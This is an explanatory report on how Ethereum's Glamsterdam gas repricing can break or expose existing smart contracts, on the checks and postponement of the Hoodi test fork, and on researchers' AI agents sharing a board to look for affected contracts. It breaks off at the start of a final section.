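# The message board for AI agents checking Ethereum's Glamsterdam upgrade

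## Ethereum, gas and the Glamsterdam upgrade

In October 2026 two Ethereum researchers, one at the non-profit laboratory Ethlabs and one at the Ethereum Foundation, set up a message board for their AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on their own by reading files, running programs and acting on the results. The agents were looking for programs on the Ethereum blockchain that would become vulnerable after its next upgrade, Glamsterdam. Both researchers had already started such a search, and the board, a shared repository on the code-hosting site GitHub, let the two sets of agents coordinate. A report of 25 October 2026 described the arrangement. On 22 October, Ethereum's developers had postponed the upgrade on Hoodi, the last public test network before the live one. The Ethereum Foundation has since announced a new Hoodi date of 15 December 2026.

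The agents on the board were mainly examining contracts that other developers had already put on Ethereum. These contracts work correctly under the present rules but might misbehave under Glamsterdam's, even if the upgrade runs exactly as designed. Possible faults in the software that carries out the upgrade, which several teams of programmers have written, were not the main concern. To understand how a working contract could start to misbehave, readers need to know what these contracts are, how Ethereum charges for running them, and why its developers want to change the charges.

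### Smart contracts

Ethereum is a network of computers, called nodes, that all keep the same record of accounts and run the same programs. Its currency is ether (ETH). A person who holds the key to an ordinary account can send transactions from it, which either pay someone or run a program. Such a program is called a smart contract. It has its own address, balance and data, and it runs whenever someone calls one of its functions. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a guide in ethereum.org's documentation, compares a smart contract to a vending machine, which always delivers the snack when given the right money and selection. The comparison comes from Nick Szabo, an early writer on smart contracts. The guide's sample contract stocks 100 cupcakes and sells them to anybody for one ether each, and only its owner can refill the stock. The contract makes each sale without a clerk, and nobody can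 reverse it.

Contracts can also call one another. A lending contract may fetch a price from one contract and move tokens through another, so one user action runs code from several independent authors.

The code at an address does not change after it is deployed. This is much of the appeal, since anyone who has read the code knows what it will do next year. But *Upgrading smart contracts*, another ethereum.org guide, says immutability can make it impossible for developers to fix a vulnerable contract. One workaround is migration. Developers deploy a corrected contract at a new address, copy the old balances across and persuade users, exchanges and dependent contracts to switch, which takes time and can cost a great deal in fees. Another workaround is a proxy, a small fixed contract that holds the data and forwards each call to a second contract containing the logic. Whoever has the authority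 can later point the proxy at new logic.

A proxy only helps if a contract's developers built one in beforehand, and users have to trust the people who control it. Some projects limit that power with a timelock, a compulsory delay before any change takes effect. This gives users who dislike a change time to leave, but it also delays urgent repairs. A contract with neither a proxy nor anyone left to organise a migration will keep running under whatever rules the network has by then.

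### Gas and state

Every step that a contract takes costs gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures and charges for the work a transaction causes. The simplest transaction, a transfer of ether from one account to another, takes 21,000 gas. What a unit of gas costs in money varies with demand. In an example from *Gas and fees*, also on ethereum.org, the network's base fee stands at 10 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether) and the sender adds a tip of 2 gwei, so the fee for the transfer comes to

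21,000 × (10 + 2) = 252,000 gwei, or 0.000252 ETH.

The network destroys the base fee, and the tip goes to the validator who adds the transaction to the record. Validators lock up ether as a deposit and take turns adding blocks of transactions.

The price of gas in money varies, but the network's rules fix how many units of gas each operation uses, and only an upgrade can change those numbers. Storing a value in a program's temporary working data uses 3 gas, while writing it to a new slot in the contract's permanent storage uses 22,100.

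The sender of a transaction sets a limit on the gas it can use. A plain transfer uses 21,000 gas, so if the limit is 50,000, the sender gets 29,000 back. If the limit is 20,000, the network rejects the transaction before it enters a block and charges nothing. If a contract runs out of gas partway through, the network undoes every change the transaction made, but the sender still pays for all the gas.

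In that case everything fails together, but a call between contracts can fail on its own. A contract that calls another can pass along only part of its gas. If the inner call runs out, the network undoes only that call's changes, and the outer contract receives a failure signal and can carry on with the gas it kept back. Whether it handles the failure sensibly depends on how its author wrote it, and sometimes on how much gas the author assumed each step would use.

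The gap between 3 gas and 22,100 has to do with state, which is the accounts, balances, contract code and contract storage that every node must keep current. Working data disappears when the transaction ends, but a new account or storage slot stays on every node's disk indefinitely, although its creator paid only once. A larger database is also slower to search. Current prices do not always match the work. For example, looking up the size of a contract's code takes two database reads, one for the account and one for the code, and the current price does not cover both. *Glamsterdam*, ethereum.org's page on the upgrade, gives 120 GiB a year as the target for state growth under the new prices, a rate meant to let people keep running nodes at home on affordable hardware.

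### How an upgrade reaches the live network

Independent operators run Ethereum's nodes and choose their software, called clients, from competing teams, so no company can push an update to Ethereum. The Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing the Platåberget Testnet* (2026) lists seven clients that execute transactions and six that handle agreement on blocks; a node needs one of each. Glamsterdam is a hard fork, a rule change that all nodes must adopt at the same moment. A node still running old software after that can no longer follow the same record as the other nodes.

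A change starts as an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, or EIP, a numbered specification. The client teams discuss EIPs on the core developer calls, weekly public meetings where they decide what goes into an upgrade and when it happens. For each upgrade, an EIP is marked as proposed, considered, scheduled or declined. *Checkpoint #6* (Nixo, 2025) reported that by the start of October 2025 developers had chosen Glamsterdam's two main features, and that smaller ones could be proposed for about another week. *EIP-7773* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2024) is the official list for the upgrade and now has twenty scheduled EIPs, plus a handful that concern only how nodes exchange data. Blockworks' *Ethereum devs finalize Fusaka testnet rollout* reported that on a call in September 2025 developers confirmed the test schedule for Fusaka, the upgrade before Glamsterdam, and approved a higher gas limit.

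Developers first test the new rules on devnets, which are small, short-lived networks. In August 2026 the Ethereum Foundation opened Platåberget, a network that anyone could join and that was planned to run for a few months, so that application developers could see what broke. An upgrade then goes to Sepolia and Hoodi, long-lived public testnets where no real money is at stake, and finally to mainnet, the live network. Glamsterdam activated on Sepolia on 6 October 2026. Hoodi was due to follow on 26 October, but that was postponed, according to the 22 October entry in the Foundation's *Protocol Announcements*. For Fusaka, the plan was to pick a mainnet date after all the testnets had upgraded, and the upgrade took nine weeks to go from the first testnet to mainnet.

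Testnets have different contracts and users from mainnet. A smooth fork on Sepolia is good evidence that the clients work and agree with one another, but much weaker evidence about the contracts on mainnet, which hold real money. Someone has to check those contracts separately.

Three organisations did much of that work. The Ethereum Foundation is a non-profit that got its first money from the original public sale of ether. It employs researchers, helps run the test networks and publishes the announcements, but the client teams decide when a fork activates. The Foundation wants Ethereum to pass what it calls the walkaway test, which means the network should keep working and developing even if the Foundation and today's core developers disappeared.

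Ethlabs is a newer, independent non-profit laboratory. The Defiant's *Five Former EF Researchers Launch Ethlabs* lists its founders as Ansgar Dietrichs, Barnabé Monnot, Caspar Schwarz-Schilling, Josh Rudolf and Julian Ma, and its backers as the companies Bitmine and Sharplink and the entrepreneur Joe Lubin. Dietrichs co-wrote the directory of Glamsterdam's price changes, and Monnot was one of the three people who led the Foundation's protocol work until the spring of 2026.

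During the Glamsterdam tests, ChainSecurity, a Swiss company that audits smart contracts, found a few projects that the upgrade would leave vulnerable. In January 2019, the Ethereum Foundation was investigating potential vulnerabilities that ChainSecurity had identified in connection with an earlier upgrade, Constantinople.

### What Glamsterdam changes, and why prices come first

Glamsterdam has three main parts. Under enshrined proposer-builder separation, Ethereum's own rules handle the division of labour between the party that assembles a block's transactions and the validator that proposes the block, which now relies on outside intermediaries. The change also extends the time for spreading the transaction data across the network from 2 seconds to about 9. Block-level access lists record which accounts and storage slots each block touches, so that nodes can fetch the data all at once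 and process unrelated transactions in parallel. Gas repricing changes the cost of operations, mainly through EIP-8037, which raises the cost of creating new state, and EIP-8038, which raises the cost of much of the access to existing state.

All three prepare for larger blocks. Each block has a gas limit, which caps the total gas its transactions can use. The limit has stood at about 60 million, enough for some 2,850 plain transfers. A limit of 200 million would allow more than 9,500, an increase that yyctrader put at roughly 3.3 times in *Glamsterdam Upgrade Set To Triple Ethereum's Execution Capacity*. Client teams met in Svalbard in the spring of 2026 and settled on 200 million as a minimum for the period after the fork. In *Protocol Cluster Updates*, Corcoran, Wedderburn and Fredrik (2026) called the target credible because of the combination of proposer-builder separation, the optimisations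 that access lists allow, and EIP-8037. The Defiant noted that the fork does not itself impose the figure on mainnet. Validators set the limit, and they could in principle raise it at any time without any repricing.

Raising the limit is risky because it counts gas, whereas a node has to handle computing time and disk space. If an operation is charged too little gas for the work it causes, an attacker can fill a block with it, so the limit has to stay low enough for nodes to survive the worst such block. Storage is a problem even without an attacker. At 22,100 gas for each new slot, a block of 60 million gas can create at most about 2,700 slots, and a block of 200 million about 9,000, and every node has to keep them all. *Glamsterdam repricings* (2026), the Ethereum Foundation's slides for a June 2026 town hall, concludes that without new gas prices, a higher limit risks denial of service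 (an attack that stalls the network by overloading it) and unbounded growth of the state.

The gas costs of state operations are also out of date. They last changed in 2021, with the Berlin upgrade, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026). The state has grown a lot since then, and recent increases in the block limit have made it grow faster.

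The price increases fall mainly on state, along with some charges for the data that transactions carry. *EIP-8007*, the directory of the price changes (Silva and Dietrichs, 2025), describes an earlier plan to raise the cost of some pure computation as well. Developers dropped those increases after researchers repeated the measurements on clients that use access lists and found that every computing operation they examined already met the target speed of 100 million gas per second at its present price. The cost of a transfer to an existing account will remain at 21,000 gas, although ethereum.org's page on the upgrade still lists a cut of up to 71 per cent, which comes from an older version of the plan.

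That same ethereum.org page says existing contracts "will continue to function normally" after the fork, which is right for most of them. But the Ethereum Foundation replayed past mainnet transactions under the new gas prices and, in work it published in August 2026, identified a small set of contracts that depend on the old prices and may break or degrade unless someone updates them in time.

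## How the new gas rules can break existing contracts

Glamsterdam will change how much gas a contract has left at each step, and some contracts depend on that amount. It will not change the code of any deployed contract or the order in which nodes carry out its instructions. As Thompson (2026) argued in *Ethereum Gas Repricing Could Change Contract Security*, code can therefore stay compatible with the network while the assumptions that made it safe stop being true.

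An invariant is a property that a program's author assumes will always hold. In a post of 6 November 2026 on the Ethereum Foundation's *Research & Development* blog, Marius van der Wijden wrote that EIP-8037 and EIP-8038 would break invariants that a few projects rely on. The two specifications change how much gas a given step uses, what a contract can find out about its remaining gas, and how much gas it may have after a failed call. Both were in Last Call, the final round of review, in late November 2026. A Foundation repository lists eight assumptions for teams to compare with their own projects' gas use, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Foundation Urges Developers and Auditors to Review Glamsterdam Gas Assumptions* (2026).

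### One price for all new state

Ethereum currently charges about 200 gas per byte to deploy contract code and about 313 gas per byte to fill an empty storage slot. *EIP-8037* (Silva, Perez and colleagues, 2025) replaces these with a single rate of 1,530 gas for each new byte of state.

A contract creates state when it writes a non-zero value into an empty storage slot. This adds 64 bytes to the database, 32 for the key that locates the slot and 32 for the value. Sending ether to an address that has no account yet adds 120 bytes. Deploying a new contract usually adds 120 bytes for its account, plus the length of its code. When an ordinary account delegates to a contract so that it runs that contract's code, the record of the delegation takes up 23 bytes. Overwriting a slot that already holds a value creates no new state, so EIP-8037 adds no charge for it.

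Multiplying by 1,530 gives the new charges. A new storage slot takes 64 × 1,530 = 97,920 gas, compared with 20,000 now, and a new account takes 183,600 instead of 25,000. For a contract of 24,576 bytes, the present maximum, the charge rises from 4,947,200 gas to 37,784,880. These charges are still small in money terms. At the average base fee of early 2026, 0.08 gwei, a new slot would cost about 0.0000078 ETH. Contracts break because they run short of gas at a particular step, and a sender who is willing to pay a little more cannot always prevent this.

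The figure of 1,530 comes from the growth target. The 120 GiB that the state may grow by in a year is 128,849,018,880 bytes. Silva and colleagues assume a block limit of 150 million gas, of which half on average goes on creating state, and 2,628,000 blocks a year. Dividing the gas by the bytes gives

(150,000,000 ÷ 2) × 2,628,000 ÷ 128,849,018,880 ≈ 1,530 gas per byte.

At a block limit of 200 million gas, Silva and colleagues put the worst-case growth of Ethereum's state at 160 GiB a year under the new prices. Under the old prices, they project 387 GiB a year. The state took up about 390 GiB in January 2026 on a node running Geth, one of the clients, and they expect nodes to slow down once it reaches about 650 GiB. Without the new prices, the state would pass that size in less than a year.

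### Two pools of gas

The new price conflicts with a rule from the Fusaka upgrade, which capped the gas of a single transaction at 2^24, or 16,777,216. The security firm Sigma Prime noted that one transaction could previously fill an entire block. If the cap also covered the new state charges, nobody could deploy a contract much larger than 7.5 kB, less than a third of the current maximum.

EIP-8037 therefore divides gas into two kinds. Ordinary gas ("execution gas" in the specification) is charged for computing and for reading and writing the database. State gas is charged for permanent growth of the database. The cap applies only to ordinary gas. The sender pays for both kinds, but they are counted separately in each block, and a block is full when the larger total reaches its limit.

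A transaction still carries only one gas limit, so the node has to split it. The node first subtracts the intrinsic gas, a charge for the transaction itself that it takes before any contract runs. Of what remains, ordinary gas gets as much as the cap allows after the same subtraction. Anything above that goes into a separate pool, the reservoir, which can pay only for new state. Take a transaction with a limit of 20,000,000 and an intrinsic charge of 21,000:

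ordinary gas = 16,777,216 − 21,000 = 16,756,216

reservoir = (20,000,000 − 21,000) − 16,756,216 = 3,222,784

The intrinsic charge cancels out, so the reservoir is 20,000,000 − 16,777,216. A transaction with a limit of 16,777,216 or less has no reservoir and uses its ordinary gas for new state.

State charges draw on the reservoir first and then on ordinary gas, but ordinary charges can never draw on the reservoir. The Ethereum Foundation's *Test State Gas Reservoir* sets out this rule for client teams to test against. In the example, the reservoir's 3,222,784 gas covers the state charge for 32 new slots, with 89,344 left over. A 33rd slot uses that remainder and another 8,576 from ordinary gas.

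Suppose the contract then empties the 33rd slot again within the same transaction. The slot no longer adds to the database, so the network returns the 97,920 gas in reverse order, first 8,576 to ordinary gas and then 89,344 to the reservoir. Silva and colleagues call this a refill. A refill also happens when a call fails and the network undoes the state the call created, although a call that runs out of gas still loses its own ordinary gas.

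Unlike the refunds that Ethereum already gives for clearing storage, a refill arrives in the middle of the transaction, and the contract can use it straight away. Ethereum gives refunds at the end of the transaction, too late for a running contract to spend them, and limits them to a fifth of the gas used.

### What a contract can learn about its gas

A contract can read how much gas remains, and many do so before a step that uses a lot of gas or to calculate how much a step has used. After Glamsterdam, this reading will include only ordinary gas. At the start of the transaction above, it would be roughly 16.8 million, which leaves out 3.2 million of the 20 million the sender supplied.

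The omission affects contracts that measure the gas used by a piece of work by subtracting the reading after it from the reading before it. If gas for new state comes from the reservoir between the readings, the measurement misses it. Refills can also distort the measurement. When a contract creates state before the first reading and undoes it between the readings, the refill can leave more ordinary gas at the second reading than at the first, making the measured gas use negative.

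If the result is negative, the call fails in a contract that uses checked arithmetic, which rejects impossible values, but with unchecked arithmetic the number wraps around and becomes enormous. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that contracts already deployed with such metering cannot be fixed. Contracts behind a proxy are presumably an exception.

Some contracts bundle several users' operations into one transaction and bill each user according to these readings. The operations share one reservoir, so gas returned from one user's operation can cover the state that another user creates, without appearing in the measured cost of either operation. Silva and colleagues require such systems to account for state gas explicitly.

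### Dearer access to existing state

*EIP-8038* (Silva, Ng and Dietrichs, 2025) covers finding and changing data already in the database. It splits the gas charge for an operation into up to three parts: loading the account or slot, writing to it, and creating it if it is new. EIP-8037 sets the charge for creation. The largest increase in EIP-8038 is for changing a storage slot, where the charge for writing rises from 2,800 gas to 10,000.

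The table combines the two proposals. Its prices are for a transaction's first access to a slot or account. Later accesses are cheaper because the node already has the data in memory.

| Operation by a contract | Gas now | Ordinary gas after Glamsterdam | State gas after Glamsterdam |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Read a storage slot | 2,100 | 2,100 | 0 |
| Look up an account's balance | 2,600 | 3,000 | 0 |
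| Change a slot that already holds a value | 5,000 | 12,100 | 0 |
| Fill an empty slot | 22,100 | 12,100 | 97,920 |
| Send ether to an existing account | 11,600 | 14,300 | 0 |
| Send ether to an address with no account | 36,600 | 14,300 | 183,600 |

Filling an empty storage slot will take 110,020 gas in total, about five times today's 22,100, but it will use less ordinary gas than it does now. Whether a step runs out of gas can therefore depend on whether the transaction has a reservoir.

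To set the access and write prices, Silva, Ng and Dietrichs ran blocks that each repeated a single operation on the various clients, using a database as large as mainnet's in March 2026. For storage, they used a specially built contract holding 10 gigabytes, as much as the largest one on mainnet. They estimated how long each operation took and converted the time into gas at 75 million gas per second, so 10,000 gas corresponds to about 0.13 milliseconds. The slowest client generally determined the price, unless its programmers could make it faster.

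Glamsterdam doesn't change the gas needed to read a storage slot, so it avoids a problem that an earlier repricing caused. When one contract sends ether to another, the recipient gets an allowance of 2,300 gas, and some ways of sending ether provide nothing more. EIP-1884 raised the gas needed to read storage, so some recipients could no longer finish within the allowance. An automated analysis in Dedaub's *Rising Gas Prices Are Threatening Our Security* found over 800 contracts that were highly likely to fail for this reason. A broader analysis flagged 7,000 that might fail along some path through their code, but with many false positives. Glamsterdam also leaves the 2,300 allowance unchanged, so a recipient that reads a single slot should still be able to finish.

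### The 63/64 rule and the safeguards built on it

When one contract calls another, it can forward at most 63/64 of its remaining gas. If it has 6,400,000 gas left, it can forward at most 6,300,000 and keeps at least 100,000.

Developers introduced the rule in 2016, in EIP-150, to stop a different attack. Calls can nest up to 1,024 deep, and an attacker could once push a contract to that limit so that its next call failed. According to *What Is Gas Griefing?*, the rule made this impossible because each level has less gas than the one above it. A transaction that started with 16,777,216 gas would have fewer than two units left after 1,024 levels.

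But because the caller keeps a share of the gas, an inner call can run out while the outer contract still has enough to continue. In an attack called insufficient gas griefing, someone supplies so little gas that part of a legitimate operation fails while the rest goes through. This can happen when the person who submits a transaction, and so sets its gas limit, is not the person whose interests are at stake. For example, a user may sign an instruction and leave a relayer to submit it, or a contract may let anyone trigger a payment that is due. Auditors have long regarded gas as a possible means of attack as well as a cost. Consensys Diligence's *Silent But Vulnerable* (2018) examined three ways gas can lead to vulnerabilities.

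Many contract authors have relied on the 63/64 rule as a safeguard. For example, a contract might pay a claim through an inner call, then record the result in five empty storage slots whether or not the payment worked. Under current gas rules, the record uses at least 5 × 22,100 = 110,500 gas. If the inner call uses up its 6,300,000 gas and fails, the outer contract has only 100,000 left, which is too little to complete the record. The outer contract then runs out of gas too, and the network undoes the whole transaction. The claim is still open, and anyone can submit it again with more gas.

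The safeguard works because if the inner call runs short of gas, the outer contract is left short too. The contract's developer may have planned this, or the contract may have been safe without anyone noticing why. In both cases, the safeguard depends on how much gas remains after a call fails.

Under EIP-8037, the 63/64 rule limits only ordinary gas. The reservoir passes to the inner call in full, and the outer contract gets back what remains of it when the call ends.

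### ChainSecurity's argument

On 13 October 2026, ChainSecurity explained why such safeguards may no longer work. A contract may get gas back after a failed operation, so it can keep running past the point where it would once have stopped. It may then record the failure permanently.

In the firm's example, a user loses a claim or the chance to retry it. Under the old rules, the shortage of gas would have reversed the whole transaction, including the failed attempt. Under the new rules, the contract may have enough gas left to finish and record the attempt as failed. Contracts often treat a failure as final for good reason. If a contract had to retry every failed payment until it succeeded, one recipient that always rejected payment could block everyone else. The contract cannot distinguish a rejected payment from one that failed because somebody supplied too little gas, since both produce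 the same signal.

Higher gas prices alone would be less likely to produce this result. They make the inner operation more expensive, but they also make it more expensive to record the outcome, and a contract that runs out of gas before recording anything does no lasting harm. Previously the outer contract was certain to stop, but with the returned gas it may now continue. Identifying the contracts at risk therefore requires tracing what each one does after a failure, not just comparing the old and new price lists.

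Two common designs do not rely on a contract running out of gas after a failed call. In the first, the contract checks beforehand that it can forward enough gas, and does not make the call if it cannot. The required amount has to allow for Glamsterdam's prices, so a figure fixed years ago may now be too low. In the second, the contract undoes the entire transaction if the call fails. The contract does not record the failure and the user can try again, but one faulty recipient blocks every other payment in the same transaction.

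Users who submit their own claims are safer because nobody else chooses their gas limit. They could still have the same problem by accident if their wallet estimated the limit from the old prices. Silva and colleagues require wallets to update their estimates for both kinds of gas.

### Contracts that stop working and contracts that become exploitable

For most affected contracts, the only danger is that a transaction fails. The Ethereum Foundation found that a higher gas limit, which the user or their wallet can set, fixed most of the problems it had flagged.

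Raising the sender's gas limit doesn't help if the contract fixes how much gas an inner call receives. For example, a contract might forward exactly 10,000 gas for a call that changes one existing storage slot. That is enough today, when the change requires 5,000 gas, but it will be too little when the change requires 12,100. The reservoir can't cover the change because it creates no new state.

The cap on ordinary gas can also stop a contract from working. Updating 2,000 existing slots in one transaction uses at least 10 million gas today, which is under the cap of 16,777,216. After the fork, it will use at least 24.2 million, all of it ordinary gas, so the update will fail unless the contract can split it into smaller batches. If the affected function is the only way to withdraw money and the contract has no proxy, the money could be stuck.

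EIP-8037 makes this kind of repair for some of the protocol's own contracts, which run at the start of every block with a fixed gas allowance. It adds 1,566,720 gas to the allowance of 30,000,000, enough to cover the state charge for 16 new storage slots. Developers of ordinary contracts with a fixed gas figure can't do the same unless they planned for upgrades. Some transactions will also fail on new networks that start with Glamsterdam's rules. Developers signed these transactions in advance, with a fixed gas limit, to install certain standard contracts at the same address on every network. Mainnet users won't be affected, because the contracts are already installed there.

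A contract becomes exploitable when someone can deliberately make a transaction succeed with a result the contract's developer meant to rule out. In ChainSecurity's example, the transaction succeeds and the harm is in what the contract has recorded. Advising users to allow more gas does not prevent this, because the attacker sets the limit and wants the operation to fail. The attacker need not gain anything, since griefing includes attacks whose only result is someone else's loss.

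A contract that calculates a negative gas cost will fail if its arithmetic is checked. If its arithmetic is unchecked, it will continue with a wrong number, which does little harm in a log but could cost somebody money if it determines a payment.

Contracts that stop working are easier to find than contracts that become exploitable, because transactions that used to succeed now fail in ordinary use. An exploitable contract may work correctly for everyone who supplies enough gas. Its weakness appears only when someone supplies too little, and under the old rules people had little reason to try this because the whole transaction would have failed.

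## How the risk was found before the last public test

On 24 August 2026, the Ethereum Foundation published the results of the first broad check of existing contracts, which replayed historical mainnet transactions under Glamsterdam's prices. The announcement came from its protocol researchers, its specifications team and EthPandaOps, a group that helps run the test networks. Because the check relied on ordinary use, it was best suited to finding contracts that would stop working.

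### Replaying past transactions

A replay runs an old transaction under new rules and compares the outcome with the original result. The Foundation sorted the transactions into four groups.

Most transactions were in the first group, where nothing changed. Those in the second group still succeeded but used a different amount of gas or differed in some other detail. Those in the third ran out of gas at their original limit but completed with a higher one. Suppose someone set a limit of 60,000 gas for a transaction that fills one empty storage slot. That is enough today, because the slot takes 22,100 gas on top of the basic 21,000. Under the new gas rules, the slot alone takes 110,020, so the transaction would fail at 60,000 but complete at 200,000.

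The fourth group, "potentially broken", failed even when the Foundation raised the limit substantially. The contracts involved typically contain fixed gas figures, or code that decides what to do based on how much gas remains. Others depend on transactions signed in advance with a fixed limit. The announcement gave no number for any of the four groups.

The Foundation also put a search tool online. A developer can paste in a contract's address and, if the replay flagged that contract, see each way it failed and which price change was responsible. Knowing the cause helps developers fix the contract, because gas from the reservoir can pay for new state but not for the higher price of accessing existing state. For contracts in the third group, the Foundation advised developers to raise the gas limits that their websites and other software supply. For the fourth group, it told them to review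 the flagged calls and test a fix on Platåberget, the public test network that had opened a week earlier. It had compiled a report on the projects with the most problems and was already contacting their teams.

### What past transactions cannot show

The announcement did not discuss the method's limits. A replay can only test what people actually did, so if nobody used a contract's emergency withdrawal during the period replayed, the results don't show whether that function will still work after the fork.

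Attacks are harder to anticipate because the historical record doesn't include transactions that an attacker would send only under the new rules. A contract could therefore have years of faultless transactions and still be exploitable after the fork.

Even if the replay included such a transaction, its result might look harmless. The transaction would succeed, so it would fall into the second group, with transactions that only used more gas. Somebody would have to examine what the contract had recorded to notice the harm.

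The replay probably also tested little of the new reservoir. Since Fusaka's cap on gas took effect in December 2025, no transaction has been able to carry enough gas to have a reservoir. Replaying these transactions with their original limits would test the new prices but not how contracts pass reservoir gas to each other. The reruns with higher limits would test that only where the new limit exceeded the cap.

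The Foundation treated its list as incomplete and told developers of unlisted contracts to review any code that contains fixed gas values or makes decisions based on remaining gas. That advice is sensible but would miss some of the contracts at risk. A contract that is safe only because of the 63/64 rule may contain no fixed gas values and never read its remaining gas, so a developer who searched the code for mentions of gas would find nothing to review.

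Another approach is to examine the code itself, which does not require an example of a past attack. Dedaub did this for an earlier repricing. For Glamsterdam, someone had to work out what a hostile sender could do under the new rules and then look for contracts where it would matter.

### From Sepolia to the postponement

On 28 September, the Ethereum Foundation announced the date for Sepolia and said the dates for Hoodi and mainnet were still undecided. Sepolia switched to the new rules on 6 October. ChainSecurity published its warning about gas returned after failed operations on 13 October.

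The warning did not immediately change the schedule. Three days later, the Foundation announced that Hoodi would upgrade on 26 October and that its gas limit would rise to 200 million at the same time.

ChainSecurity said it had found 13 real-world examples and was privately telling the owners before publishing the details. This made the warning much harder to dismiss as theoretical, but outsiders could not check the examples. The 13 were only those the firm had found so far, not an estimate of how many vulnerable contracts existed.

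Keeping the details private had an unusual advantage here. Attackers can exploit an ordinary software flaw as soon as they find it, but these contracts were safe on mainnet until the upgrade replaced the old gas rules. Ethereum's developers controlled the upgrade date, and a delay gave every owner more time, including owners nobody had yet identified.

On 21 October, pcaversaccio, a pseudonymous security researcher, called for a reassessment. The Foundation announced the postponement the next day, four days before Hoodi was due to upgrade, and gave no new date. According to NewsBTC's *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Test On Hoodi Over Smart Contract Compatibility Questions* (2026), developers wanted more time to investigate how EIP-8037 interacts with existing mainnet contracts, and the Foundation had not published a definitive diagnosis of any particular exploit or failure. Van der Wijden later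 wrote on the Ethereum Foundation's *Research & Development* blog that developers had delayed the fork because of ChainSecurity's findings and would not upgrade Hoodi until they had resolved the issues. Work on Hegotá, the upgrade planned after Glamsterdam, continued in the meantime.

Hoodi's node operators had to act on the postponement because some had already installed software with the old date. A node that switched rules on 26 October while the others did not could have ended up on an incompatible chain, so the Foundation told operators to check the revised instructions for both of their clients. Developers also dropped a gas limit increase they had planned for the same time.

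Hoodi holds no real money, so upgrading it would not have endangered anyone's funds. The reason to wait was presumably that Hoodi was the last public test before mainnet. If developers had upgraded it and then decided to change EIP-8037, they would have needed another fork on Hoodi, as they already would on Sepolia.

### Whether the analysis came too late

The developer Derek Chiang argued that the analysis had come too late. The dates support his criticism. Silva and colleagues had created EIP-8037 on 1 October 2025, a little over a year before ChainSecurity's warning. By then, the new rules were already running on one of the two long-lived testnets, and the other was less than two weeks from its planned upgrade.

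In the developers' defence, the rules were still changing well into 2026. According to the meeting notes *Glamsterdam Repricings #4, Mar 18, 2026*, Silva was still measuring operations to set the prices in EIP-8038. The team hoped to have final numbers by early April to give the community enough time to update its contracts. *Glamsterdam Repricings #5, April 1, 2026* records that developers were still debating how to refill state gas after a failure. ChainSecurity's warning depended on this kind of detail. An audit in February might have had to be repeated in May, when, according to The Defiant, developers finalised EIP-8037.

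That still leaves about five months between the final design and the warning. The Foundation used part of that time for the replay, which addressed failed transactions more directly than attacks. Its earlier notice about Platåberget had also focused on things that would stop working, such as wallets and gas estimators that assume a fixed maximum gas limit. The possibility that an upgrade could endanger deployed contracts had already come up with Constantinople in 2019.

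On 29 January 2026, before the design was final, Elowsson (2026), who co-wrote EIP-8037, published *Failure modes in EIP-8037 and state-gas scaling*. He examined economic failures, specifically what would happen to Ethereum's capacity if users wanted to create much more or much less state than the designers expected. No contract malfunctions in either case, although the title might suggest that he had foreseen the problem.

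He starts from the rule that only the larger of a block's two gas totals counts. The base fee adjusts until that total averages half the block limit. Ideally, users use equal amounts of ordinary gas and state gas, and both totals settle near half the limit. If they use much more state gas, it alone pushes up the fee, which discourages ordinary transactions even though the block has plenty of room for them.

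Elowsson assumed that users had been spending 70 per cent of their gas on ordinary operations and 30 per cent on creating state. Let *p* be the factor by which the gas cost of state rises, and *d* the factor by which users cut the amount of state they create for each unit of ordinary gas. The new ratio of ordinary gas to state gas is then

r = (0.7 × d) ÷ (0.3 × p).

For a tenfold increase in the block limit, to 600 million gas, he estimated that state would cost 18.9 times as much gas as before. If users did not change their habits, *d* would be 1 and

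r = 0.7 ÷ (0.3 × 18.9) ≈ 0.123.

State gas would settle at half the limit and ordinary gas at about 6.2 per cent of it (0.5 × 0.123). Most of the new capacity would go unused. If users halved the state they created for each unit of ordinary gas, ordinary gas would reach 12.3 per cent of the limit. The two would balance only if users cut that ratio by a factor of 8.1. If they cut it further, the imbalance would reverse, and the state would grow more slowly than the designers intended.

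These figures apply to an earlier version of EIP-8037, in which the price of state rose with the block limit. The current version fixes the price, so the factor of 18.9 no longer applies to Glamsterdam. Still, nobody can reliably predict how much less state people will create when it costs more. Elowsson suggested either letting the price adjust automatically or correcting the balance by hand in a later fork. He developed the second idea in *EIP-8372* (Elowsson, 2026), a draft dated 6 August.

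He therefore did not anticipate ChainSecurity's finding in his study. He treated users as buyers who respond to prices, whereas ChainSecurity considered a sender who deliberately makes part of a transaction fail. Even a perfect balance between the two kinds of gas would not protect a contract against that sender.

The specification gives Chiang's criticism some support. In the version current in late November 2026, Silva and colleagues still wrote that more analysis was needed to understand the effects on applications. The deadline they listed for comments in the final round of review was 1 November, six days after Hoodi was originally due to upgrade.

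ChainSecurity's warning came before any money was at risk and before developers had set a mainnet date. But at Fusaka's pace of nine weeks from first testnet to mainnet, Glamsterdam would have gone live around 8 December, only eight weeks after the warning. In that time, people would have had to find the vulnerable contracts, contact their owners and get repairs through timelocks. If a contract had no proxy, they would have had to persuade its users to move their money.

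## How two researchers' agents came to share a message board

In October 2026, ChainSecurity's auditors and two researchers at Ethlabs and the Ethereum Foundation were all looking for vulnerable contracts. The two researchers had each independently started a search with AI agents, and they set up the message board when they found that their searches overlapped.

Derek Chiang, the developer who thought the analysis of the new gas rules came too late, described the episode in an article on X. Cointelegraph, a cryptocurrency news site, covered it in a digest on 25 October. According to this account, the agents found many potential problems. Chiang also compared the episode with an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

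All five founders of Ethlabs had been senior researchers at the Foundation, according to The Block's *Bitmine, SharpLink and Joe Lubin back Ethlabs nonprofit*. Even in this small circle, two people could begin much the same search without knowing it. Duplicate searches waste money and computing time on some contracts while others go unexamined, and a contract's owner can receive two separate reports of one flaw. But duplication has some value, because a suspicion about a contract deserves more weight when two agents reach it without seeing each other's notes than when one reads the other's conclusion and agrees with it. Sharing a board gives up some of that independence to cover more contracts.

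"Potential problems" is also a weaker claim than it may sound. An unconfirmed flaw reported by an agent is called a candidate, and many candidates turn out to be false when tested. There is also no evidence that the board caused the postponement of the Hoodi upgrade. Van der Wijden attributed the postponement to ChainSecurity's findings, and the Cointelegraph digest appeared three days after the upgrade was postponed.

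### What the researchers have not published

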